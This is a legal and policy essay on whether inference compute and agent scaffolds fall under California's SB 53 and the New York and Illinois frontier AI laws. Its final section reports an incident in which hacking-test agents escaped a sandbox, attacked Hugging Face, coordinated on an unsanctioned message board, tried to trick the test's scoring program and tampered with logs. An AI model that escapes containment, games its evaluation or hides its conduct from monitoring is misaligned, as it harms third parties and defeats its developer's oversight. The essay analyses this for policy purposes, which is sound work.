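The last assumption is the biggest problem for Ord's example. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training scored higher at any given token budget, and that the curves flattened in every period studied. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a similar exchange rate, with one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute replacing one of training compute. It also assumes that most individual techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude in total, while Ord's example needs three.

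The same data allow a cleaner comparison between two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher at every reasoning setting. It also gained about five times as much as the smaller one from extra reasoning on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. On easier work, extra inference seems to be a better substitute for training, though this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

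Ruiloba Portilla measured only single runs, not repeated attempts with a filter. For tasks where a computer can check the answer, a given amount of inference compute may therefore replace more training compute than those measurements imply.

### What bigger budgets add

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most careful measurements so far. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. The models could summarise earlier work when they ran short of context space, and could submit any number of new answers.

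| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | New limit, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

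The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, and their limits less than doubled, so their small gains don't mean that computation is unimportant for software. HealthBench is the real exception, because it barely improved with more than 600 times the tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

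Some of these gains are less reliable than they look. The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also credited each model with its best submission, even when the model had no way to identify it. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 without it.

AISI also tests hacking, which the scaffold comparisons left out. On its short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured at 80% success rather than METR's 50%. On longer simulated attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million, which takes no particular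 technical skill, produced gains of up to 59%.

Newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens. On a simulated attack on a company network, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, while its later Mythos Preview levelled off only near the end of the attack. In these tests, using more tokens widened the gap between strong and weak models.

AISI compared models by release date, not by training compute, so its results don't establish that inference adds to training but can't replace it, a conclusion that would support training thresholds. A newer model that makes excellent use of inference may still be below the American training-compute threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 releases are.

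### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. One problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had proved that they can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

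OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run, in which agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them that result. The staff later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them among the groups. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

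The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or 13 million each, which is less than AISI allows a single agent on a hacking exercise. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the model. If it has a trillion active weights, writing each token took about 2 × 10^12 operations, for a total of 2.6 × 10^23, or about a quarter of 1% of 10^26. Reading files and messages would add to the total, perhaps many times over, but a company can evidently use a very large amount of computation on one question without coming near what a large training run needs.

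The result is much weaker evidence of what a weak model could do. OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The model was still in training at the time, and staff switched the agents to a newer version partway through. OpenAI reports no run in which an older model had the same tools, guidance and number of tokens, so readers can't separate the model's contribution from that of the 10,000 copies. The company also doesn't give the model's training compute, so the run can't be used as an example of inference lifting a model over the threshold.

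### Whether cost keeps this to a few companies

One reply to Ord is that heavy inference is expensive, so at first only a few rich organisations can use it, and a regulator can monitor them. A developer pays for training once but for inference every time the model is used. Ord adds that if each task takes 100 times the inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, which limits how quickly a new ability spreads.

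The Navier–Stokes run fits this reply. OpenAI executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

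Other long runs are far cheaper. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which a model rebuilt a large piece of software without seeing its source code. One attempt ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the price of a 100-million-token run on its simulated company network:

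| Model | Weights | Approximate cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone can download | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Anyone can download | $1.19 |

At these prices, money is hardly an obstacle, but the models' limited ability still is. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 and then stalled. The network had no defenders, so a real attack would probably be harder.

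Prices are also falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a $6.5 million result would cost between $65,000 and $260,000 after two years. Nobody knows whether a rate taken from benchmarks applies to research mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to look better on benchmarks than they are. The decline seems fairly certain, but its speed is unknown. Ruiloba Portilla finds that costs fall by a median factor of 73 a year, while other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000.

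The cost of reaching a given score has fallen partly because better models need less inference, as well as because chips are cheaper. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

The argument that cost limits such runs therefore holds only for the most expensive ones, and probably only for a few years. It is also a poor defence of a training threshold, because Anthropic could pay for 10,000 agents whether or not the model running them exceeded that threshold.

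## Can a scaffold bring a model or its builder under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

A scaffold alone almost certainly can't bring a model or its builder under the California, New York and Illinois laws, because all three set their thresholds by the number of operations used in training, and attaching a scaffold uses practically none. However, the definitions are more open to argument than this suggests, and they become hard to apply when the builder of an agent also fine-tunes its model.

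### Four nested definitions

Each of California's main terms builds on the one before. In the text of the Act, archived as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), they run as follows:

- An "artificial intelligence model" is "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy" and can work out from its input how to produce outputs that affect the physical or virtual world.
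- A "foundation model" is an artificial intelligence model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
- A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.
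- A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold.

A whole agent arguably meets the first definition. A scaffold brings someone under the law only if it also helps to meet the third.

### Is an agent a "model"?

The coding agent that fixed the leap-year bug is a machine-based system. Its autonomy varies with its settings, and its outputs change files on a computer. The phrase about autonomy arguably describes the agent better than the bare model, which can only produce text for another program to act on. The statutory definition also closely resembles the OECD's definition of an "AI system", a term that usually includes the software around a model. A court that read the statutory definition literally could treat the scaffold as part of the model.

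The phrase "other material modifications" supports this argument because it isn't expressly limited to changes in the weights. A different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 30 points, which is a material change in any ordinary sense. The Act's purpose also supports the argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks "with no meaningful human oversight" and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user, and a model can hardly do either without software that carries out its decisions.

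Even if a court accepted all of this, the threshold would still be a number of operations. The Act adds the computing used for a modification to the total, whatever the modification achieves. Writing a scaffold takes almost no computing, and testing one takes a little more. If a builder used 10 billion tokens to test versions of a scaffold on a model with 400 billion active weights, at two operations per weight for each token, the testing would take 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a hundredth of 1% of the threshold. Customers' later use of the agent adds nothing to the total.

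Two other clauses in the Act distinguish a model from the software around it, which suggests that the drafters didn't think of the scaffold as part of the model. The Act defines "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to others for "combination with other software". Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

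Courts also often limit a general phrase at the end of a list to things like the items before it. Here those items are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change a model's weights. On that reading, "other material modifications" would cover further training on new text or merging two models, but not a program that calls the model from outside.

The California legislature's findings are also hard to reconcile with a broad reading. In one, the legislature explains that it kept the law narrow to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In another, it acknowledges that models from such companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The legislature evidently knew that a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and chose to deal with that later.

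Treating the whole agent as the model could take some products outside the law's definition of a foundation model. That definition requires a model to be designed for general output, and an agent that only handles hotel refunds probably isn't, although the model inside it is.

The broad reading would matter for agents that combine several models. Suppose a scaffold has one model plan the work and another write the code, and their developers trained them with 6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. If the agent is a single "model", its parts took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, just over the threshold. But the Act refers to "the original training run", in the singular, and each model had its own, so a court would probably not add them together.

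### Learning in the weights and learning outside them

Two hypothetical companies want to make the same model better at repairing software. Each runs it through a million repair jobs of 100,000 tokens, using a scaffold with a file editor and a code runner. If the model has 400 billion active weights, each company's jobs take about 8 × 10^22 operations.

The first company uses the results for reinforcement learning. It scores the attempts and adjusts the weights, which takes another 2.4 × 10^23 operations under the 6 × N × D rule. The attempts should count too, because reinforcement learning can't happen without them, so the company adds about 3.2 × 10^23 operations to the model's legal total.

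The second company's engineers read the failed attempts and rewrite the scaffold's instructions without changing the weights. The company adds at most the 8 × 10^22 operations for the attempts, and only if a scaffold is a "material modification" and testing is part of the computing for it. The two companies' agents might still fix exactly the same bugs.

An agent's memory raises the same issue on a smaller scale. The Act defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. An agent's notes file also affects its outputs, but the builder can correct a line in the file or give it to an agent running on a different model, so it would be odd to call the file a modification of the first model.

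If the builder fine-tunes the model on the notes instead of saving them to a file, the training operations count toward the compute threshold. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens of notes a night would add 2.4 × 10^19 operations each time, or about 9 × 10^21 over a year. The law therefore treats a notes file and updated weights differently, but at this scale the difference would never decide whether the law applies.

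It matters for very large training programmes like Grok 4's post-training. Improvements such as Toolformer's add very little training compute, even when they are trained into the weights.

### A builder with an open-weight model

Suppose a builder downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy) that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. The builder fine-tunes it with another 10^24 operations and puts it in a scaffold. Assume, for illustration, that the scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on the builder's task.

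training compute in law = 4 × 10^25 + 10^24 = 4.1 × 10^25

performance on the task ≈ that of a model trained with 5 × 4.1 × 10^25, or about 2 × 10^26

Legally, the model has 41% of the operations needed to exceed the threshold, but on that one task it performs like a model with twice the threshold number of operations.

The builder's 10^24 operations is a large amount of fine-tuning. If the model has 400 billion active weights, it is enough to train on roughly 420 billion tokens, about 1,600 times as many as Toolformer used. To cross the 10^26-operation threshold, the builder would have to add another 5.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly one and a half times the original training run.

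Any gain above about 2.4, not just a gain of 5, would raise this model's performance above what 10^26 operations would produce on the same task. The real gain could be smaller, or there might be no meaningful figure.

A competitor that reached the same performance by training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer in all three states. Neither the builder in the example nor the company that trained the open-weight model would be one, because 4 × 10^25 is also below the threshold. Two systems can therefore do the same work while only one developer has any duties under these laws. The example doesn't show that the laws miss the most capable system, because the competitor could add a scaffold too and move ahead again.

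### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's amended law, as published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's four definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine says the Illinois law closely tracks both. That is true of most terms, but the Act published by the Illinois General Assembly differs in two places that matter here.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
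| Artificial intelligence model | A machine-based system with varying autonomy | Same | No definition of the phrase; "artificial intelligence" has its meaning from another Act |
| Frontier model | Above 10^26 operations, including later modifications | Same | Same |
| Frontier developer | Has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much computing | Same | Trains or starts to train a frontier model using that much computing |
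| "Person" includes a group acting in concert | Not among the Act's definitions | Yes | Yes |
| Clause on distillation | None | None | None |

The argument that an agent is a "model" is weaker in Illinois, because its Act lacks the wording about a machine-based system with varying autonomy. A court there would probably start from what engineers ordinarily mean by a model, the weights and the procedure for using them.

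If two companies plan a model's training together and share the work, New York or Illinois could use the definition of "person" to treat them as one developer and count all their operations. A builder who only downloads a public model isn't acting in concert with whoever trained it.

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". None of the three laws expressly counts the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. New York's earlier text included a provision written for models distilled from a frontier model. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes that text as covering some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. The 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the whole article of the law that contained the provision.

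A regulator could still argue that running the teacher to generate training examples is part of the computing used to train the student. That inference would usually add few operations. The far larger number used to train the teacher would not count toward the total unless a court read the definition very broadly.

### Who is the frontier developer?

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025), a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, asks whether builders who fine-tune open-weight models have to include the original model's training compute in their own total. Curl answers that the California statute "seems to say yes".

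Curl's example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and the original training and fine-tuning together used more than 10^26 operations, Airbnb might technically be a frontier developer. It might have no way of knowing, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much computing it used to train Qwen, and a regulator would have the same difficulty.

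Under the opposite reading, only a company's own training would count, so it could fine-tune an open-weight model and offer something close to a frontier model with little oversight. Curl names as examples Cursor, which makes a coding tool, Harvey, which makes a legal assistant, and the chatbot company Character.AI.

The cumulative count seems right for deciding whether the *model* is a frontier model. The definition includes both the original run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model", and the Future of Privacy Forum also read it that way. But to be a frontier *developer*, a person must also have used, or intend to use, at least that much computing power to train the model, a condition Curl doesn't discuss. This most naturally means the person's own computing. On that reading, Airbnb could fine-tune a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer.

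A regulator could still argue that the builder takes on the whole computing total, because the condition refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. Counting only the person's own computing would keep the condition from being redundant, since the definition already requires the developer to have trained a frontier model. However, the condition might instead be meant to cover a company that has started a large training run but not finished it.

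The two readings give these results in California and New York:

| Original training | Builder's training | Frontier model? | Builder is a frontier developer, own computing only | Builder is a frontier developer, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | 10^24 | No | No | No |
| 9.9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^24 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
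| 2 × 10^26 | None, scaffold only | Yes | No | No |

The first company used 9.9 × 10^25 operations for the original training, just under the threshold, and the builder's fine-tuning took the model over it. If only a company's own computing counts, neither company is a frontier developer, and nobody is responsible under the law for the frontier model.

A builder that only adds a scaffold is outside the definition on either reading, because it has not trained a model. This includes a company that pays for access to a frontier model and sells an agent built on it. The builder has no frontier developer duties of its own, whatever tools it connects and however long it lets the agent run. The company that trained the model is still a frontier developer, so its duties may extend to how customers use the model.

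The penalty clause for New York's registration requirement comes closest to an exception. It refers to "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model", and agent companies operate models. But the requirement itself applies only to large frontier developers, and the Act never defines a "large frontier model". The broader wording in the penalty clause looks like loose drafting and is a poor basis for a duty on builders.

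Under California's law, a company of any size is a frontier developer if it trains a frontier model. On the running-total reading, even a start-up with no revenue could qualify through a modest fine-tuning job. Curl describes the law as applying to companies with revenue above $500 million, but that figure only defines the large frontier developers.

Illinois lawmakers considered a rule on who counts as the frontier developer of a modified model. An early Illinois draft used California's definition of a frontier developer. On 19 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a replacement, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), with the shorter definition that became law and two sentences on modified models. The first said that the original trainer would not be the frontier developer of a version modified by an unaffiliated person. The second said that the person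 who modified it would be the frontier developer if they met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version". Two days later, Edly-Allen filed another amendment that deleted both sentences.

The deletion alone doesn't show why lawmakers made it. They may have wanted original trainers to stay responsible for what others did with their models, or they may have thought the sentences unnecessary. Even if the sentences had stayed in, they would have left unclear whose computing to count, and they would not have covered someone who only added a scaffold. An agent might qualify as a "derivative version" of a model, but its builder would still have had to train something to be covered.

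The final Illinois definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It omits California's wording about the computing power the person has used, which makes it somewhat easier to attribute the original training to a later builder. A company in Airbnb's position therefore has slightly more reason to worry in Illinois than in California.

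Curl proposes a compromise in which California would count the running total but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in developing AI, such as Google and Microsoft. This would exclude Airbnb and might include Cursor. It would not change the result for a company that only makes scaffolds, or for the builder in the worked example, whose total is too low under any method of counting. Curl expects the Department of Technology to make the change, but only the legislature can do so.

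### A company with models on both sides of the line

Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute shows how much these definitions matter for a company clearly at the frontier. In the essay of 4 December 2026, Kaplan, like McCandlish, put most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 operations. Kaplan also wrote that in many cases they used "considerably less", a line backslashN quotes.

The statement is about most models, so some may well be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded it while several Opus models did not. This guess is uncertain, because Nesov had previously estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for the early Opus 4 models, three times the threshold, and now thinks that was too high.

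In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained one frontier model. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model and has no expiry date, so the company would keep that status even if its later models fell below the threshold. The Illinois definition uses the present tense, "trains", so a company that has stopped training frontier models could argue that it is no longer covered.

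The company's status doesn't make all its models frontier models. Suppose a developer trained model A with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025. In 2026 it used better algorithms to train a more capable model, B, from scratch with 8 × 10^25 operations. These laws would require the developer to publish a report when it releases A, but not when it releases B. An agent built on B could outperform every agent built on A without containing a frontier model.

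If the developer trains B further with 2.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the running total rises from 8 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26 and the updated version is a frontier model. Each update's total includes the operations used to train earlier versions, so a line of models can cross the threshold gradually without any single large training run. Scaffold improvements don't add to the total, so B would remain at 8 × 10^25 if the developer only released better harnesses for it, even ten of them.

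The developer could also train B partly on A's outputs. Curl warns that companies might use distillation to avoid the law by training a large model and then releasing a smaller one with similar abilities. The developer would still be a frontier developer because of A, but B would be a separate model with its own, lower total. If the developer kept A internal, the public would use only a model that the law doesn't classify as frontier.

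A company whose models are all below the compute threshold is not a frontier developer in any of the three states, however capable its models are and however much it earns. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, which makes such a company more plausible than it was when California chose the threshold. A new competitor could reach the 2026 frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, add the best scaffold available and sell the resulting agent to the public without becoming a frontier developer.

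## Once a model is covered, do the state laws' duties follow it into agents?

The duties extend only partly to agents. A large frontier developer has to consider what its model could do as an agent, both for customers and inside the company, but it probably doesn't have to publish anything new when it puts an already released model in a better scaffold. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents, which broke into another company, and California officials concluded that the state's reporting rule did not apply.

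The clauses discussed here are California's unless New York or Illinois differs.

### Autonomy in the definition of catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's copy of the Act, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, or its supply of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

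- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot could help with a weapon just by answering questions, but cyberattacks, thefts and escapes require a system that acts, which in practice means an agent. Autonomy is therefore part of the test here, although it doesn't affect whether a company is covered.

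Two criminals could each use an agent to do a billion dollars of damage to a power company, one by giving it a target and leaving it to run unattended, the other by approving every command. Only the unattended attack clearly fits the cyberattack clause. The supervised attack is ordinary computer crime with a better tool, and the drafters may have thought existing criminal law was enough for it. It's harder to say whether the clause covers someone who clicks "allow" two hundred times without reading anything, because the Act doesn't define "meaningful" human involvement.

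It doesn't define "single incident" either, which matters for agents because one model can run as many copies. If 100,000 copies each stole $20,000, the total would be $2 billion. A prosecutor would call the thefts a single incident because they had one cause, while the developer would probably call each theft a separate incident.

Every agent is a model combined with other software, but the exclusion for such combinations does not exempt agents in general. It applies only when the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and in an agent the model chooses the actions. If the model sends a water company's control system a command to open the wrong valves, it has contributed to the flood, even though other software moved the valves. The exclusion fits a case where the model correctly requests a payment of $100 and a faulty payment program sends $100 million. The main definition already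 requires a material contribution, so the exclusion removes very little.

### Assessing agents before release and inside the company

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company determines whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it reviews this work before deciding to deploy the model or "use it extensively internally".

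Because deploying a model includes supplying it for combination with other software, a developer that sells access to agent builders would struggle to argue that their agents were unforeseeable. However, the Act lets the developer decide which agents to consider and how thoroughly to examine them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A framework that describes very little testing with scaffolds might therefore satisfy the clause.

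The duties on internal use fit agents best. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. Neither duty depends on whether the model is new. If engineers give a year-old model a new harness and let it run overnight on the company's servers, the internal use has changed even though the weights haven't, and the next assessment ought to cover the new use.

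However, the company has to provide a summary only of "any assessment" it makes, and the Act sets no minimum for what an assessment contains. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a rule rewards companies for assessing less often or less carefully. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments also removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential.

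### A new scaffold on an old model

The Act also requires a transparency report from any frontier developer that deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on those uses, and basic facts such as its release date. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

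Suppose a company releases a model in January. The model's report describes a chat assistant and a coding tool that asks permission before each command. In June, the company puts the same weights in a product with a web browser, memory and access to the customer's email, and lets it work unattended for three days. Does the June product need another report?

On the most natural reading, the company doesn't owe a report for the June product, because the duty applies to a modified version of a model and the product uses the January model unchanged. The Act's definition of "deploy" also distinguishes modifying a model from combining it with other software.

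The opposite reading, which treats the whole agent as the "model", is stronger here than for the trigger, because the reporting clause doesn't count operations. On that reading, the June product is a version with far more autonomy than January's. The modification could easily be substantial, given how far two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A reader of the January report would also learn little about the risks of an agent that works alone for three days.

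In practice, the company makes the initial decision, because its framework must describe how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". One company could write that only further training counts. Another could promise a new report whenever a scaffold raises a dangerous-capability score by some fixed amount or lets agents run unattended for longer than a day. A large frontier developer must comply with its framework, so the second company would be legally bound by its promise, while the first would not have to make new disclosures for the June product. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new wording and a justification within 30 days.

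A company's freedom to define "substantially modified" has a limit. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports, but only large ones must write frameworks. The term must therefore have a meaning independent of what a company writes, or a small developer could never know when the duty applied. The attorney general could argue that criteria which ignore a huge jump in ability misread the statute. That argument is reasonable, though a company could reply that the legislature would hardly have asked for its criteria if they didn't matter.

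The likely results in California are:

| Change after release | Who makes it | New transparency report? |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Developer | Yes, if the change is substantial |
| New agent product on the same weights | Developer | Probably not, unless its framework counts such changes |
| Three-day runs instead of one-hour runs | Developer | Probably not, unless its framework counts such changes |
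| New scaffold for the developer's own staff | Developer | No, but the risk belongs in the confidential internal-use assessment |
| Browser, memory and email access | Downstream builder | No |

The builder owes no report because it isn't a frontier developer, and the developer owes none because it has supplied nothing new. A builder can therefore make a large change without anyone having to decide whether it was substantial, which is the weakest point in the reporting duty for agents.

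The ban on false statements might apply to some June launches. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. If the company kept claiming after June that it limits this risk by ensuring the model never acts without permission, it could be in breach. It could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

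### Who checks a company's own wording?

Two public disputes, both about new models rather than new scaffolds, show how much depends on the wording of a framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI believes it complied. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

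In September the group made another allegation, about OpenAI's Astra models. It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If a company can dispute what its framework required for a new model, it will be easier to dispute what the framework requires for a new harness on an old model.

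Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained to Fortune about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company in effect picks its own safety plan, then has to follow it and be honest about it.

There is a decent case for this approach. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk practices because they hold much of the technical expertise. The evidence they disclose is then supposed to inform later laws. A legislature that had tried in 2025 to list the scaffold changes that matter would probably have produced a poor list. But the approach also depends on somebody verifying companies' claims, and verification is less developed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the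 San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

Illinois requires yearly independent audits. California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but amendments removed them. The Illinois audits start in 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Levi and colleagues write that the auditor examines both the company's compliance with the Act and its internal controls. The auditor's report must explain each deviation, and the company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

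For agents, an auditor could usefully check whether a company applied its own test for a substantial modification to each product it launched that year. The auditor might find that nobody had considered one of the products. But if the company's criteria cover only changes to the weights, the company could pass the audit without a new report.

Large frontier developers must register with New York's new office, which at least gives the state permanent staff who can learn how these companies define their terms. But the duties the office oversees still fall on the developers, not the agent builders.

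### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without general internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

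The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

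| Kind of incident | Harm required | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No physical injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | A listed kind of act, with far too little damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no physical injury |
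| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

Everything therefore depends on the deception category, which has three parts that could each defeat a claim.

The first is deception. When Arnold and Llerena went through the definition in July, they couldn't tell whether the agents had hidden anything or had simply used every available means to complete the task. Stronger evidence has since come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored the test, and tried to tamper with logs. That is deceptive by any ordinary standard. But the statute requires deception that subverts the developer's "controls or monitoring",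 and a scoring program is arguably neither. Escaping from the sandbox certainly defeated a control, but the agents did it by exploiting a software flaw, which isn't obviously deception. The attempted log tampering comes closest to meeting the definition, if OpenAI's monitoring relied on those logs.

The exception for evaluations applies when an evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably doesn't apply, and their reading seems better. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, and nothing suggests it was testing whether its agents would deceive it. If any evaluation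 were enough, a developer could avoid the category by keeping its most dangerous agents permanently under test.

The remaining requirement is an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the risk somewhat, and the damage to Hugging Face was far below a billion dollars. But the statutory list includes unsupervised cyberattacks, and hundreds of agents together carried one out against a real company while their developer believed it had contained them. This looks like evidence of greater risk, which the clause requires rather than actual damage.

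On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Snow spoke 17 days before Greenblatt summarised the investigators' findings, so the office may not have considered the evidence of log tampering. It held the same position in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

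OpenAI had by then published its own account. KQED notes that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. If OpenAI also sent the state a voluntary report under SB 53, outsiders couldn't request a copy, because that law exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act. The report might not contain much, since the state's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

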